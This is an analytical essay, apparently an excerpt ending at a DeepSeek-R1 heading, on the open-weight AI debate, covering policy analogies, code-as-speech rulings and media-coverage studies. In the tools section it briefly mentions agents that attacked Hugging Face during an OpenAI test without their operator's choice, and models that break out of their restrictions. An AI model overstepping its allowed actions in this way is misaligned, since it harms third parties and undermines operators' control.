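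In *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, the software developer Tom Bedor (2026) answered the economic argument by arguing that software companies have long shared the basic parts of their products and competed on the rest. He listed companies that could profit from free models, including chipmakers, start-ups that sell related services, and large businesses that want lower bills. This shows that private money for open models exists, but not that there is enough to pay for the most expensive ones. Bedor also labelled the closed developers "toll collectors".

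Critics also call advocates of open models reckless. Andreessen complained that "fear-mongering and doomerism" made AI engineers look like "reckless villains". A reckless person knows about a risk and disregards it. This does not describe Andreessen well, since he admitted that criminals would use AI and proposed ways to stop them. The word would fit a developer that published a powerful model without testing it.

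Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, described Moonshot's alleged distillation of Claude as "IP theft and industrial espionage". Moonshot denies this. Investigators can check the accusation, unlike the label "communism". Even if it is true, it would not be an argument against open weights, because a company can distill a rival's model and keep the result closed.

### Whether Anthropic is a "primary opponent" of open models

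Frank's Wilson Center article lists Anthropic and think tank analysts who study cyber, biological and similar threats as the "primary opponents of open source AI" in the United States. As evidence, Frank writes that Anthropic has taken many public positions that are "overtly or implicitly hostile to open models", presenting these models as security risks or products of theft.

Anthropic's statements support only part of this. The company warns about powerful open-weight models and did not sign the July letter, but in his reply to the letter Amodei rejected a ban and proposed the same tests for closed models. Frank's article is undated and may be older than that reply. Anthropic could accurately be called a critic of releasing the most capable models without tests, but "opponent of open source AI" implies that it wants to stop open models in general, which its published positions do not show.

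Frank could still be right. If Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied privately against Chinese open models, which Amodei denied Anthropic did, then Anthropic's public statements are a poor guide to what it wants, and OpenAI also belongs on Frank's list. Frank also fears a licensing system that would effectively close all models, and a strict enough testing law might do that to the most capable open ones.

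Frank's description of the other side is less accurate. He writes that virtually all the rest of the industry, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, does not believe in the risks people associate with language models. But all three admitted that open weights carry real risks when they signed the July letter.

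## Mathematics, software, speech, tools or weapons: the analogies tested

People in this debate disagree about what an AI model is like. Marc Andreessen compares AI to mathematics, while the investor Vinod Khosla compares it to the atomic bomb. Each comparison suggests a policy, because people know roughly how governments treat mathematics and bombs.

### How an analogy brings rules with it

The broadest survey of such comparisons is Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023). It lists 55 analogies for AI, from brains and demons to electricity and nuclear weapons, and sorts them into five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has.

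Lawyers often decide which rules should apply to a new technology by asking which familiar thing it resembles. Maas gives the example of copyright lawsuits against the makers of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, in which the plaintiffs called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training pictures. If that is right, the rules on copying apply. Critics replied that the models store no copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which is not normally copying. The outcome depends largely on which comparison the court accepts.

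Maas thinks an analogy can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. But it can hide an important trait of the new technology or suggest one that isn't there. A practical way to test an analogy is to identify the feature that justifies the rule in the familiar case, then check whether AI models share it. Shops can sell hammers to anyone partly because a hammer does only what the person holding it makes it do. If a model sometimes does things its user did not choose, that justification is weaker for the model, even if it resembles a hammer in other ways.

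| Analogy | What it gets right | What it leaves out | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Weights are numbers, and models run on ordinary arithmetic | What these particular numbers cost to find and what they let a computer do | Leave publication alone and regulate harmful uses |
| Software | Anyone can copy, run, test and adapt a published model | People cannot read weights like source code or combine their repairs | Publish, so that outsiders can find flaws |
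| Speech | Researchers share models to communicate, and language models produce text | Weights mainly instruct a machine | Make the government justify any limit in court |
| General-purpose tool | Most uses are harmless, and the user chooses the task | An agent chooses many of its own steps | Hold the user responsible |
| Weapon | Some uses could be catastrophic, and nobody can recall a release | Models have wide civilian use, and copying them is cheap | Secrecy, security vetting and government control |

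### Mathematics

"AI isn't nukes, it's math," Andreessen wrote in March 2024, in an online argument covered by Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. A slogan with the same message is "you cannot ban linear algebra". Linear algebra is the mathematics of lists and tables of numbers, and it does describe most of what a language model does. In a simple layer of a model, the program takes a list of numbers *x* that represents the text so far, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds another list *b*, and passes the result through a simple function *f*:

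*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

The program repeats this kind of calculation with different weights until it has a score for every possible next word or word fragment. Students learn the multiplication in a first university course. A law against it would be absurd, since engineers, statisticians and video game designers all depend on it.

A law about releasing weights would restrict the distribution of a particular *W* that a company spent a great deal of money to find, not multiplication itself. A person can know all of linear algebra without knowing those numbers. Every digital file is also a number in this sense, including a film, a list of stolen passwords and a computer virus. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for 3D-printed guns, federal appeals judges on the Third Circuit pointed out that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware are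 not unconstitutional just because they restrict what programmers can express.

The word "cannot" in the slogan may mean that a ban would be wrong or that it would not work. The second claim is fairly strong once copies are circulating, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked. It is much weaker before then, when one company holds the only copy and a government knows where to find that company.

The best precedent for the slogan is encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. An encryption method is mathematics, and in the 1990s the United States required a license to export encryption software. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), officials told the law professor Peter Junger that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but that he would need a license for an electronic version if it contained the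 controlled software. The distinction made little sense, because anyone abroad could have bought the book and typed in the code.

That loophole existed because the code was short. At 5,000 numbers to a page, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill 560 million pages. The encryption story is therefore a good warning about trying to control ideas that fit in a textbook, but a weaker one about trying to control files that people can only share electronically.

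### Software

The main safety argument that advocates of open release, including Zuckerberg, borrow from software is that many people examining a system will find its flaws. In software, this depends on people being able to read the code.

Dario Amodei disputed the comparison with open-source software in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on July 30, 2025. Kantrowitz had asked whether customers might replace Anthropic's models with free ones. According to a transcript on The Singju Post, Amodei answered that with open-source software "you can see the source code", whereas with AI "we can't see inside the model". He added that the benefit of many people building on each other's work "doesn't quite work in the same way". He called open source "a red herring" and said that when a rival releases a model, he asks only whether it is better than Anthropic's at the things that matter.

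Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported a remark by Amodei as a claim that open-source development of current AI is impossible. What Amodei said was milder, and The Decoder reported it more closely. The stronger claim would also be hard to defend, because volunteers developed the language model BLOOM in the open.

Amodei is right that people can't read a model's weights the way they read source code, but they can also find flaws in a model by testing it or by studying its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Amodei accepted that some of this access is valuable. He said cloud services increasingly let customers fine-tune closed models, and that Anthropic was looking into letting them examine activations too. But Anthropic would decide who gets this access and could take it away. So openness may well be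 a red herring for a business that just wants the best model, but it matters to a researcher whose findings might embarrass the developer.

Nvidia replied that thousands of start-ups and developers were making AI safer, and accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". The statement, as Lichtenberg quoted it, included no example of a flaw that these developers had found or fixed. A list of such flaws would have been a better answer to Amodei, especially if it identified the ones people could find only because they had the weights.

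Maas adds a problem that would remain even if people could read weights perfectly. Publishing a software flaw has usually helped defenders, because they can repair the program. But when a model is good at writing fraudulent messages, the weakness is in the people who believe them, and an update can't fix that. Disclosing everything may therefore not favor defenders in AI as it has in software.

### Speech

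The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of American governments to restrict speech. If publishing weights counts as speech, a government that wants to ban it will have to justify the ban in court. Supporters of open release took this argument from programmers who fought the export rules on encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both his code and his academic paper about it. Bernstein sued and won, and in 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld his victory, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. The judges gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs and people can hardly read. They later withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel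 could rehear the case, but the government settled first. The ruling therefore has no legal force, though other courts still cite it.

Peter Junger's case produced a broader ruling that still stands. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. The judges said a court should consider what code can do when deciding whether the government's rule is justified, and that national security can outweigh free speech. They sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

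Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) shows how little protection the speech argument can give code, even when a court accepts it. The defendant had posted a program that bypassed the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that programmers can communicate through code, but it upheld the law against distributing such programs because the law was aimed at what the code made a computer do.

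A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers an activity, and then whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. The usual summary of these cases, "code is speech", leaves out the second question. To answer it, the judges in the code cases used a test called intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important purpose other than suppressing speech and must not restrict more speech than necessary. The government must also show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", as the Sixth Circuit put it, quoting the Supreme Court. For open-weight models, the dispute would probably be about marginal risk, since a government would find it hard to show that a ban prevents harm if people can do the same damage with models that are already available.

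In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others applied these cases to AI. They warned the US government that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment" and hinder scientific discussion. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) likewise argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict publishing open models.

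The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagreed that April in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argued that courts protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to each other, and that nobody uses weights this way. To illustrate, he printed the code for a tiny model next to its weights. A beginner could follow the code, but even an expert could not say what the numbers mean. He thinks weights resemble object code because they mainly tell a computer how to run the model.

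Rozenshtein borrowed an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr, to answer the claim that weights at least communicate something about themselves. The best way to explain how a padlock works may be to hand someone the padlock. But the same is true of almost any object, so if this made the padlock speech, everything would be speech. Rozenshtein also considered whether weights might be protected as scientific data, like seismograph readings, but answered that people mostly use weights to run a model, not to learn about the world.

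He allowed two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, in which case the First Amendment would apply but the government could still win. And a restriction on weights might interfere with people's right to use a model, just as a government couldn't justify banning a video game on the ground that its object code isn't speech. Rozenshtein thought the second exception would seldom matter because most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud. This is the weakest part of his argument, because some people need the weights to do what no cloud service will let them do. They include researchers who study a model's internal workings and users who want answers that closed models refuse to give. Rozenshtein generally supports open models, so his conclusion doesn't come from hostility to them.

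The most important ruling since then came from the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions for printing a gun, and Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, sued. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that anyone claiming its protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. The judges rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use and cannot perform a task by itself. They preferred to compare code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical products even though they contain information.

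The judges told courts to look at:

- what kind of code it is,
- how people use it,
- who is communicating with whom,
- what the code is for, and
- what it says, if anything.

The judges did not decide whether gun files pass this test. Defense Distributed lost because it had not described its files in enough detail and declined a chance to add more. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling improves technology companies' chances of getting protection for code, but that the result will depend on how expressive the code seems to judges.

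The case may not be over. Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court on August 10 (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026, docket), asking it to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court told New Jersey in September to respond by October 26, and notes that a single justice can make such a request.

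The Third Circuit's test was not written for AI, but it suggests that there may be no single answer for all weights. A researcher who publishes a small model alongside a paper, so that colleagues can check a claim about how it works, is communicating with them and has a fairly good case. A company that publishes a large model so that businesses can run it is mostly distributing a product, so its case would be weaker, even if its files were in the same format as the researcher's.

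Other lawyers base their arguments on what models write. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information from any source. He adds that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, wants courts to apply strict scrutiny, which is tougher than intermediate scrutiny and which few laws survive. These arguments are strong against a law that dictates what chatbots say about politics. They are weaker against a limit on releasing weights that can help someone make a virus, because the government would be objecting to a capability, not an opinion. They also protect closed developers such as OpenAI as much as open ones, since both make editorial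 choices.

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe accept part of the speech argument. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) allows that the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs some protection. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about human extinction. Dean Ball of OpenAI wants more protection, but he doubts that the old slogan "code is speech" will be enough. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he urged lawyers to look for the best cases to bring and to move beyond "'code is speech' copium", meaning wishful thinking. He thought it should count for quite a bit that the technology is a large *language* model.

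### General-purpose tools

People who call AI a tool want governments to treat models like kitchen knives. If someone kills with a knife, the law punishes the killer, not the shop that sold it. The comparison fits most of what people do with AI. The same model can write an invoice or a fraudulent email, and a developer can't list every use in advance. A rule against fraud also applies equally to someone who uses an open model, a closed model or no AI at all.

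The tool analogy still supports some duties for developers, because even with ordinary tools the user isn't responsible for everything. A car company is liable for faulty brakes, and the Third Circuit noted that the First Amendment does not fully shield manufacturers from liability when defective code in their products causes damage. Maas also lists the comparison of AI with a "foundation" on which others build, which draws attention to the developer's liability because a fault in the original model can spread to every product built on it.

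The tool analogy fits less well when the model acts as an agent. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can read the answer and decide what to do, but someone who gives an agent a goal leaves many of the decisions to the model. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test were tools, OpenAI was their user, even though it didn't choose the attack or know about it at the time.

It may still be right to hold OpenAI responsible, because it started the agents, stood to benefit from the test and was in the best position to supervise them. This differs from the reason we blame a person who stabs someone, which is that they chose to do it. The law already has similar rules. Employers often have to pay for harm that employees do at work, and people who keep dangerous wild animals can be liable even if they were careful. Maas includes both agents and animals in his survey, and observes that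 the agent comparison directs attention to the system's goals and to harmful interactions among several agents.

The person running an open-weight agent is usually the only one who can watch it, so it makes sense to hold that person responsible for supervising it. But if the model tends to break out of its restrictions no matter who runs it, punishing one user after another will not solve the problem. The developer could have looked for that tendency before release, and only the developer could have stopped the weights from spreading. Holding users responsible also works only when the threat of punishment deters them and they can pay for the damage. That is often true of businesses and sometimes true of fraudsters, but no individual could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

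### Weapons

The best-known use of the weapons analogy came from a quarrel about OpenAI. On the first weekend of March 2024, after Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, Khosla posted a message supporting the company. His firm had invested $50 million in it in 2019. Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", and said that AI was even more serious for national security because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China.

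Andreessen answered by taking the comparison literally. He wrote that if AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI should have rigorous security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead, he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He assumed that China was downloading American AI research every night, though Confino reports no evidence from him for this. Andreessen then called every part of the scenario absurd, said that AI was math, and argued that both companies and open-source developers should be free to pursue it.

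This was a good reply to anyone who wants wartime secrecy only when it stops competitors from publishing, but it did not refute Khosla, who accepted much of it. He agreed that the leading AI companies needed better security, and said the government should both provide and require cyber protection. Yann LeCun joined in to complain that nobody was asking to ban closed AI, while some people were lobbying to ban or limit open AI by invoking either military and economic security or "the fantasy of existential risk".

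Khosla's comparison with the Manhattan Project is right on one important point, since a country can't take back a dangerous capability after giving it to a rival. But the project made a single kind of product for a single customer, and keeping it secret deprived ordinary people of very little. Keeping a general-purpose model secret stops hospitals, schools and small businesses from using it for harmless purposes.

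Nuclear weapons and AI models also differ in how easily they can be copied, which gives both sides of the debate an argument. A published bomb design does not give anyone a bomb, because enriched uranium is extremely hard to make and governments can control the materials even if the design gets out. Published weights are much closer to a finished product, since anyone with enough computers can run them. Releasing a truly dangerous model is therefore worse than releasing a bomb design. But governments also can't control weights the way they control nuclear weapons, because there is no equivalent of uranium for inspectors to count. Chips are the closest equivalent, but they have many uses besides AI.

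The Manhattan Project analogy can support more than one policy. Khosla appeared with Senator Todd Young at a Washington forum in May 2024, and Upstream's notes for the recording included the questions of whether the United States should form a new Manhattan Project and whether anyone would open-source the old one. A new Manhattan Project would be an effort to build AI faster. Khosla told Andreessen that he did not want to slow the most advanced AI, because he considered hostile states a far bigger danger.

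The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that restricting AI models as if they were weapons can create the security risk it is meant to prevent. If companies give their best bug-finding models only to selected partners, he says, volunteers who maintain open-source software will miss flaws that well-equipped attackers can find. Antirez thinks open models are not yet dangerous enough to count as weapons, but he does not conclude that developers should publish everything forever. He thinks AI is approaching that level of danger, and that when it gets there the laboratories will need strong common rules so that no single company decides on its own whether a model is safe.

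## What studies of newspaper coverage found

A year after Khosla and Andreessen argued about comparing AI to the Manhattan Project, The Wall Street Journal was discussing the same comparison. Many people first meet the arguments about open models in a newspaper, and few will check a model's license to see what "open" means. Paris, Guo and Moon, who had earlier examined what "open" means in other academic fields, carried out the most detailed study of this coverage so far, *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics* (2025). They analyzed 223 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal, USA Today, the French daily Le Monde and China Daily, China's state-run English-language newspaper.

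### How the researchers chose and coded the articles

The researchers searched Google and each newspaper's own website for eleven phrases, including "open source AI", "open model" and "open weights", and used French translations for Le Monde. The search covered January 2020 to March 2025 and produced 2,427 articles, not counting duplicates. Most were irrelevant, probably because one of the phrases, "open ai", is also the name of a company. The researchers kept an article only if at least one sentence was entirely about openness in AI.

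Tamara Paris, the first author, then read all 223 articles in full. For each one, the researchers recorded the main topic, based on the headline and opening paragraph, and how much of the text concerned openness. They studied the content using reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher labels passages by their content and then groups the labels into themes. This method can pick up unexpected arguments, but the results depend on one person's reading, and the paper reports no check by a second coder. That hardly matters for counting how many articles contain the words "open source", but it matters more for judging whether a journalist presented a claim as fact or as somebody's opinion.

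### Openness as business news

Only 16 of the articles (7%) date from before June 2023, although Stable Diffusion and LLaMA were already in circulation by then. The newspapers published 79 articles (35%) in the ten weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Those ten weeks account for 65% of China Daily's articles but only 14% of The Washington Post's.

The largest group, 94 articles, was mainly about a company or a model release. Another 43 were about governance and ethics, and 25 about security and safety. Even among the 30 articles devoted entirely to openness, 18 focused on a company or a release. So readers mostly came across openness when a company had something to announce, and in connection with a few companies. Llama appeared as an example of an open model in 77 articles, DeepSeek's models in 64 and Mistral's in 37.

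### What newspapers called open

Of 156 English-language articles, 146 used the term "open source" for an AI system or model, and 4 used "open weight" or "open weights". (The totals for the five English-language papers add up to 158, a negligible difference.) French journalists mostly borrowed the English term, which appears in 63 of Le Monde's 65 articles. Seventeen articles in the whole collection called an AI system "open source software".

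Paris and colleagues also found 92 passages that defined openness in AI. Of these, 35 mentioned source code, 6 weights and 4 data, while 40 did not say which part of the system was open. Definitions that mention only source code are partly right, since developers often publish the code that runs a model, but they leave out the weights, the file that makes the model worth downloading.

The definitions gave more detail about what people can do with an open model. Forty mentioned modifying it and 47 mentioned doing things freely or for free, but only 10 mentioned studying or inspecting it. Readers would therefore learn that people can get and change an open model, but not why outsiders might be able to check it. Yet 31 articles named transparency or accountability as a benefit of openness. Some of them said that open models let researchers examine the training data, though very few of the models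 that newspapers called open source allow this.

Some articles contained clear mistakes. USA Today reported that the DeepSeek app was completely open-source, but DeepSeek had published the model's weights and kept the app proprietary. The researchers also object that Le Monde called GPT-2 open in one article and closed in another, though this is less clearly an error, because OpenAI first withheld the full model and later released it.

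### Benefits, risks and whose opinion they are

About twice as many articles mentioned a benefit to society as mentioned a risk. The researchers also recorded whether each passage presented its claim as fact, or as an opinion or a matter of dispute.

| Claim about openness | Articles that mention it | Passages that present it as opinion or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits society in some way | 147 of 223 (66%) | 178 of 318 (56%) |
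| Improves security or safety | 28 of 223 (13%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| Creates risks for society | 71 of 223 (32%) | 87 of 136 (64%) |
| Benefits the company that releases the model | 59 of 223 (26%) | 41 of 108 (38%) |

The benefits in the first row include the safety benefits in the second. Articles mentioned innovation more than any other benefit, in 81 cases, while 41 mentioned democratization or inclusiveness. Misuse was the most frequently mentioned risk, in 44 articles. Another 15 articles called openness risky without naming a specific harm. Newspapers rarely mentioned that publishing a model's weights makes some attacks on it easier, a risk that researchers discuss.

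Journalists were right to attribute most claims about safety to a source, since experts disagree about them. They were less careful with claims about benefits to companies, stating 62% of them as fact. A release may well win a company customers or free labor from outside developers, but that is an empirical question too, and the company has a reason to exaggerate.

The gap between 66% and 32% doesn't show that newspapers favored open models. An article counts as mentioning a benefit even if it quotes one executive's promise and then casts doubt on it. The totals also depend on which newspapers the researchers chose. China Daily supplied 54 of the 223 articles, almost a quarter, and was consistently positive about openness. Excluding that newspaper would probably narrow the gap.

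The dominance of company news may also have made the coverage more favorable. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of AI coverage in three high-profile American dailies, found that the tone was generally cautious but more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Articles about the release of a model can easily take this form.

### Where the either-or frame comes from

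Paris and colleagues criticize the newspapers for treating openness as a choice between two options. Very few articles mentioned that a model can be open to different degrees. Very few contained arguments specific to the kind of AI in question, even though publishing a program that makes deepfakes has different consequences from publishing one that classifies films.

However, the researchers don't blame only journalists for the either-or frame, which often came from the people quoted in the articles, including executives, engineers, researchers, regulators and government officials. Very few of these speakers expressed a nuanced opinion, and as a group they made stronger claims than academic researchers do. For example, academic work suggests that openness could help people find bugs, while speakers in the newspapers said it would make AI, or even the world, safer.

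This finding is plausible but less well supported than the word counts, because the researchers give no number for it. Reporters also choose whom to call and which sentence to print. Someone who described staged release or access for selected researchers at length may appear in the article only as a critic of open source. To find out whether speakers or reporters simplified the argument, researchers would have to compare news articles with full interviews or with the speakers' own writing, such as Amodei's reply to the July 2026 letter.

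The researchers give journalists several pieces of advice:

- Don't call an AI model "open source software" or "free software".
- Use "open weights" for models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, whatever their developers call them.
- Check a developer's claims against public resources such as the European Open Source AI Index.
- Say which kinds of AI a benefit or risk applies to, and which degree of openness.
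- Interview a wider range of people, because Meta is overrepresented in American coverage and Mistral in French coverage.

The advice about "open weights" is easy to follow and would prevent many of the errors. The advice about when to write "open source AI" is harder to apply because the researchers accept two standards. One is the Open Source Initiative's definition. The other also includes fully documented models such as BLOOM, whose license prohibits some uses. A journalist who follows the second standard would call BLOOM open source despite restrictions like those critics object to in Llama 2.

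### What the sample leaves out

Keyword searches miss articles that discuss the subject in other words. The keyword list included "open weights" but not "open-weight", so the search may have missed some articles that used the more accurate term. The researchers studied only newspapers, not television, podcasts or social media, and the six they chose don't cover the full range of political opinion in any of the three countries.

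China Daily is a poor guide to Chinese journalism as a whole because it publishes in English for foreigners and follows the government's agenda. It was the only one of the six papers that never mentioned a debate between open and closed AI, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that Chinese developers were arguing intensely about whether to share their latest work.

The collection also ends in March 2025, before Meta closed its main models, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter appeared. Newspapers may use different words now. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) uses the more accurate term, "open-weight". One headline can't establish a trend, but repeating the count on articles from 2026 would show whether there is one.

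### China as a generous country or a rival

Emma Lupano, who studies Chinese media at the University of Cagliari, examined how China's official press writes for different readers in *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (2025). Lupano compared 27 commentaries from the Chinese online edition of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, with 15 articles from its Italian edition, all published in the first months of 2025.

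The Chinese commentators wrote little about DeepSeek's technology or its founder. They stressed above all that its models were open source, and they presented this business decision as evidence that China is generous. One commentary described the work of DeepSeek and other Chinese start-ups as "technological equality" that could benefit every nation. The commentators contrasted this with "small yard, high walls", a phrase for American restrictions on technology that they also applied to companies such as OpenAI that keep their models closed. The Italian edition made the same contrast but was more boastful, reporting that DeepSeek had shaken the "invincibility" of American technology.

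In Entman's terms, American protectionism is the problem and Chinese openness is the remedy. The frame leaves out that DeepSeek could stop publishing weights at any time. Lupano compared commentaries in one language with a mixture of commentaries and news reports in the other, so some of the difference in tone may come from the type of article. But the study explains how China Daily could be so consistently positive about openness, since the official press treats openness as a national virtue.

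American newspapers have long covered Chinese technology as a contest. Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, coded 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology from The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Competition was the main frame in 39% of the Times articles and 57% of the Journal articles, while cooperation was the main frame in 7% and 3%. The paper gives its period as 2016 to 2023, but its yearly tables place every article between 2016 and 2020. The study therefore offers little evidence about open models, but it suggests that the rivalry frame was well established before DeepSeek existed.

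Xie and Jiang also recorded the source of each frame. Governments and companies together accounted for about three quarters of the articles in each newspaper. Experts and scholars accounted for 13% in the Times and 7% in the Journal, and members of the public for about 2% and 1%. These figures support the advice to interview more kinds of people, although the articles covered Chinese technology in general.

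Yang and Zhang reached a similar conclusion in *Frame Analysis of Chinese Science and Technology Coverage in Mainstream American Newspapers*. They studied three American papers between 2008 and 2024 and found that reports on Chinese science were organized around politics, economics and society more than around the science. A journalist who covers Chinese technology told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters should not approach every story as a contest between the United States and China, because there is more cooperation than people think, especially among open-source researchers.

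### Whether American news is unusually gloomy about AI

Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang complained that warnings of doom dominate public discussion of AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) offers some relevant evidence. It used two language models to identify the moral and tone of 8,924 articles about AI from twelve English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East.

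North American articles drew cautionary lessons more often than articles from other regions and put less emphasis on innovation and collaboration. About 33% of them were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But among 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI, 41% of the North American ones were negative. Much of the negative tone therefore seems to come from North American journalism in general, not from a special fear of AI. Adjusting for tone reduced the difference in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions from 15 percentage points to 5.

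That adjustment may go too far. A warning about AI is itself negative, so removing the effect of tone could also remove some of the caution that the researchers wanted to measure. Even so, two thirds of the North American articles were neutral or positive, and the negative ones covered many topics besides human extinction. The articles end in September 2024, so they can't be used to test Huang's 2026 remark about messaging that is 90% about the end of the world, but they suggest it is exaggerated as a description of the news.

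### What OpenAI's own words show

Journalists get much of their vocabulary from companies, so the language of company announcements matters too. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analyzed 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 used the word "ethics" or a related form. In 2024, OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "risk" 386 times, but "ethics" only 7 times. The paper concludes that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower language of safety and compliance.

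These totals partly reflect how much OpenAI published each year, though that can't explain why "safety" was so much more common than "ethics". The study reports detailed yearly counts for nine words, but "open" is not one of them, so it shows little of that word's history. It cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of how Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, redefined openness as openness in spirit. A word count would miss that change in meaning because the word stayed the same.

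The study's counts of the word "policy" are an even clearer example of this problem. OpenAI used it 143 times in 2017, more than in any later year, but mostly in the machine learning sense of a rule by which a system chooses its next action. The company was publishing a lot of research on such systems at the time. Anyone who looked only at the totals would think OpenAI had lost interest in regulation just as it was starting to discuss it.

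### Coverage in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how newspapers covered open models in 2026. The closest in date is a study of 12,000 articles from 2025, which the media-monitoring company Carma describes in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, appeared in 19% of the articles, second only to ChatGPT at 36%. That is a great deal of attention, but Carma only counted names and did not measure what the articles said about openness.

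The evidence on 2026 coverage is mainly impressions. Wang (2026), in *The Global Danger of China’s State-Controlled AI Models*, wrote that the debate about Kimi K3 focused overwhelmingly on economic competition and national security, and neglected how Chinese models could affect the information people receive. This matches the older studies of American coverage, but Wang did not count articles and was arguing for more attention to the effects on information.

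### Why word counts don't reveal beliefs

None of these studies measured what readers thought before or after reading an article. A count of 146 articles containing "open source" doesn't show how many people read them or how those people understood the term. Journalists may also choose words their readers already use, in which case the coverage would reflect public opinion as well as shape it.

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions that their counts don't support. Xie and Jiang call negative reports more influential because they tend to be longer and cite more varied sources, but an article's length has no effect on readers who stop after the headline. Paris and colleagues found that The New York Times tended to discuss benefits and risks in the same article, while Le Monde and The Washington Post more often separated them. They are more careful about the effect on readers, suggesting that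 it may differ even when the overall totals are similar, because earlier experiments and surveys had linked one-sided articles to more polarized opinions.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in which following AI news could produce both trust and fear. Interviews can help explain such reactions. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) combined a computer analysis of news and Twitter posts with interviews, which revealed the problems people were using particular frames to address. But people can't always tell an interviewer which article changed their mind. To establish that "open source" makes readers trust a model more than "open weights" does, researchers would have to give similar groups the same article with only that term changed.

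## How the news told five model releases

Individual cases can show who first offered journalists a story and whether later evidence supported it, which article counts can't. Five releases show how the story about open models changed: Llama 2 in 2023, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists at least 18 key open-weight releases since February 2023, and these five are not a fair sample because they attracted unusual attention. They reveal little about how journalists cover an ordinary release, and they may make the coverage look more dramatic than it usually is.

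### Llama 2: a free rival to paid models

Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The largest version had 70 billion parameters. Meta called the model open source and free for research and business, and much of the early coverage presented it as a free rival to the models that OpenAI and Google were selling. That coverage followed Meta's account and described a contest between American companies.

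Both "open source" and "rival" needed correcting. Within days, the Open Source Initiative objected that the license was too restrictive to count as open source. Meta's own paper reported that Llama 2 performed much worse than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

The argument about danger that year was also mostly about companies and regulators. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, collected quotations from both sides. Andrew Ng feared that governments would slow innovation dramatically by requiring licenses for large models. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, warned of extreme risks, but only from "some highly capable foundation models likely to be developed in the near future". It agreed that open-sourcing had done a lot of good for most software. So the two sides were partly talking about different models. China became important to Llama's story mainly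 in November 2024, when Reuters reported on the researchers linked to the Chinese military.

### DeepSeek-R1: the "Sputnik moment"

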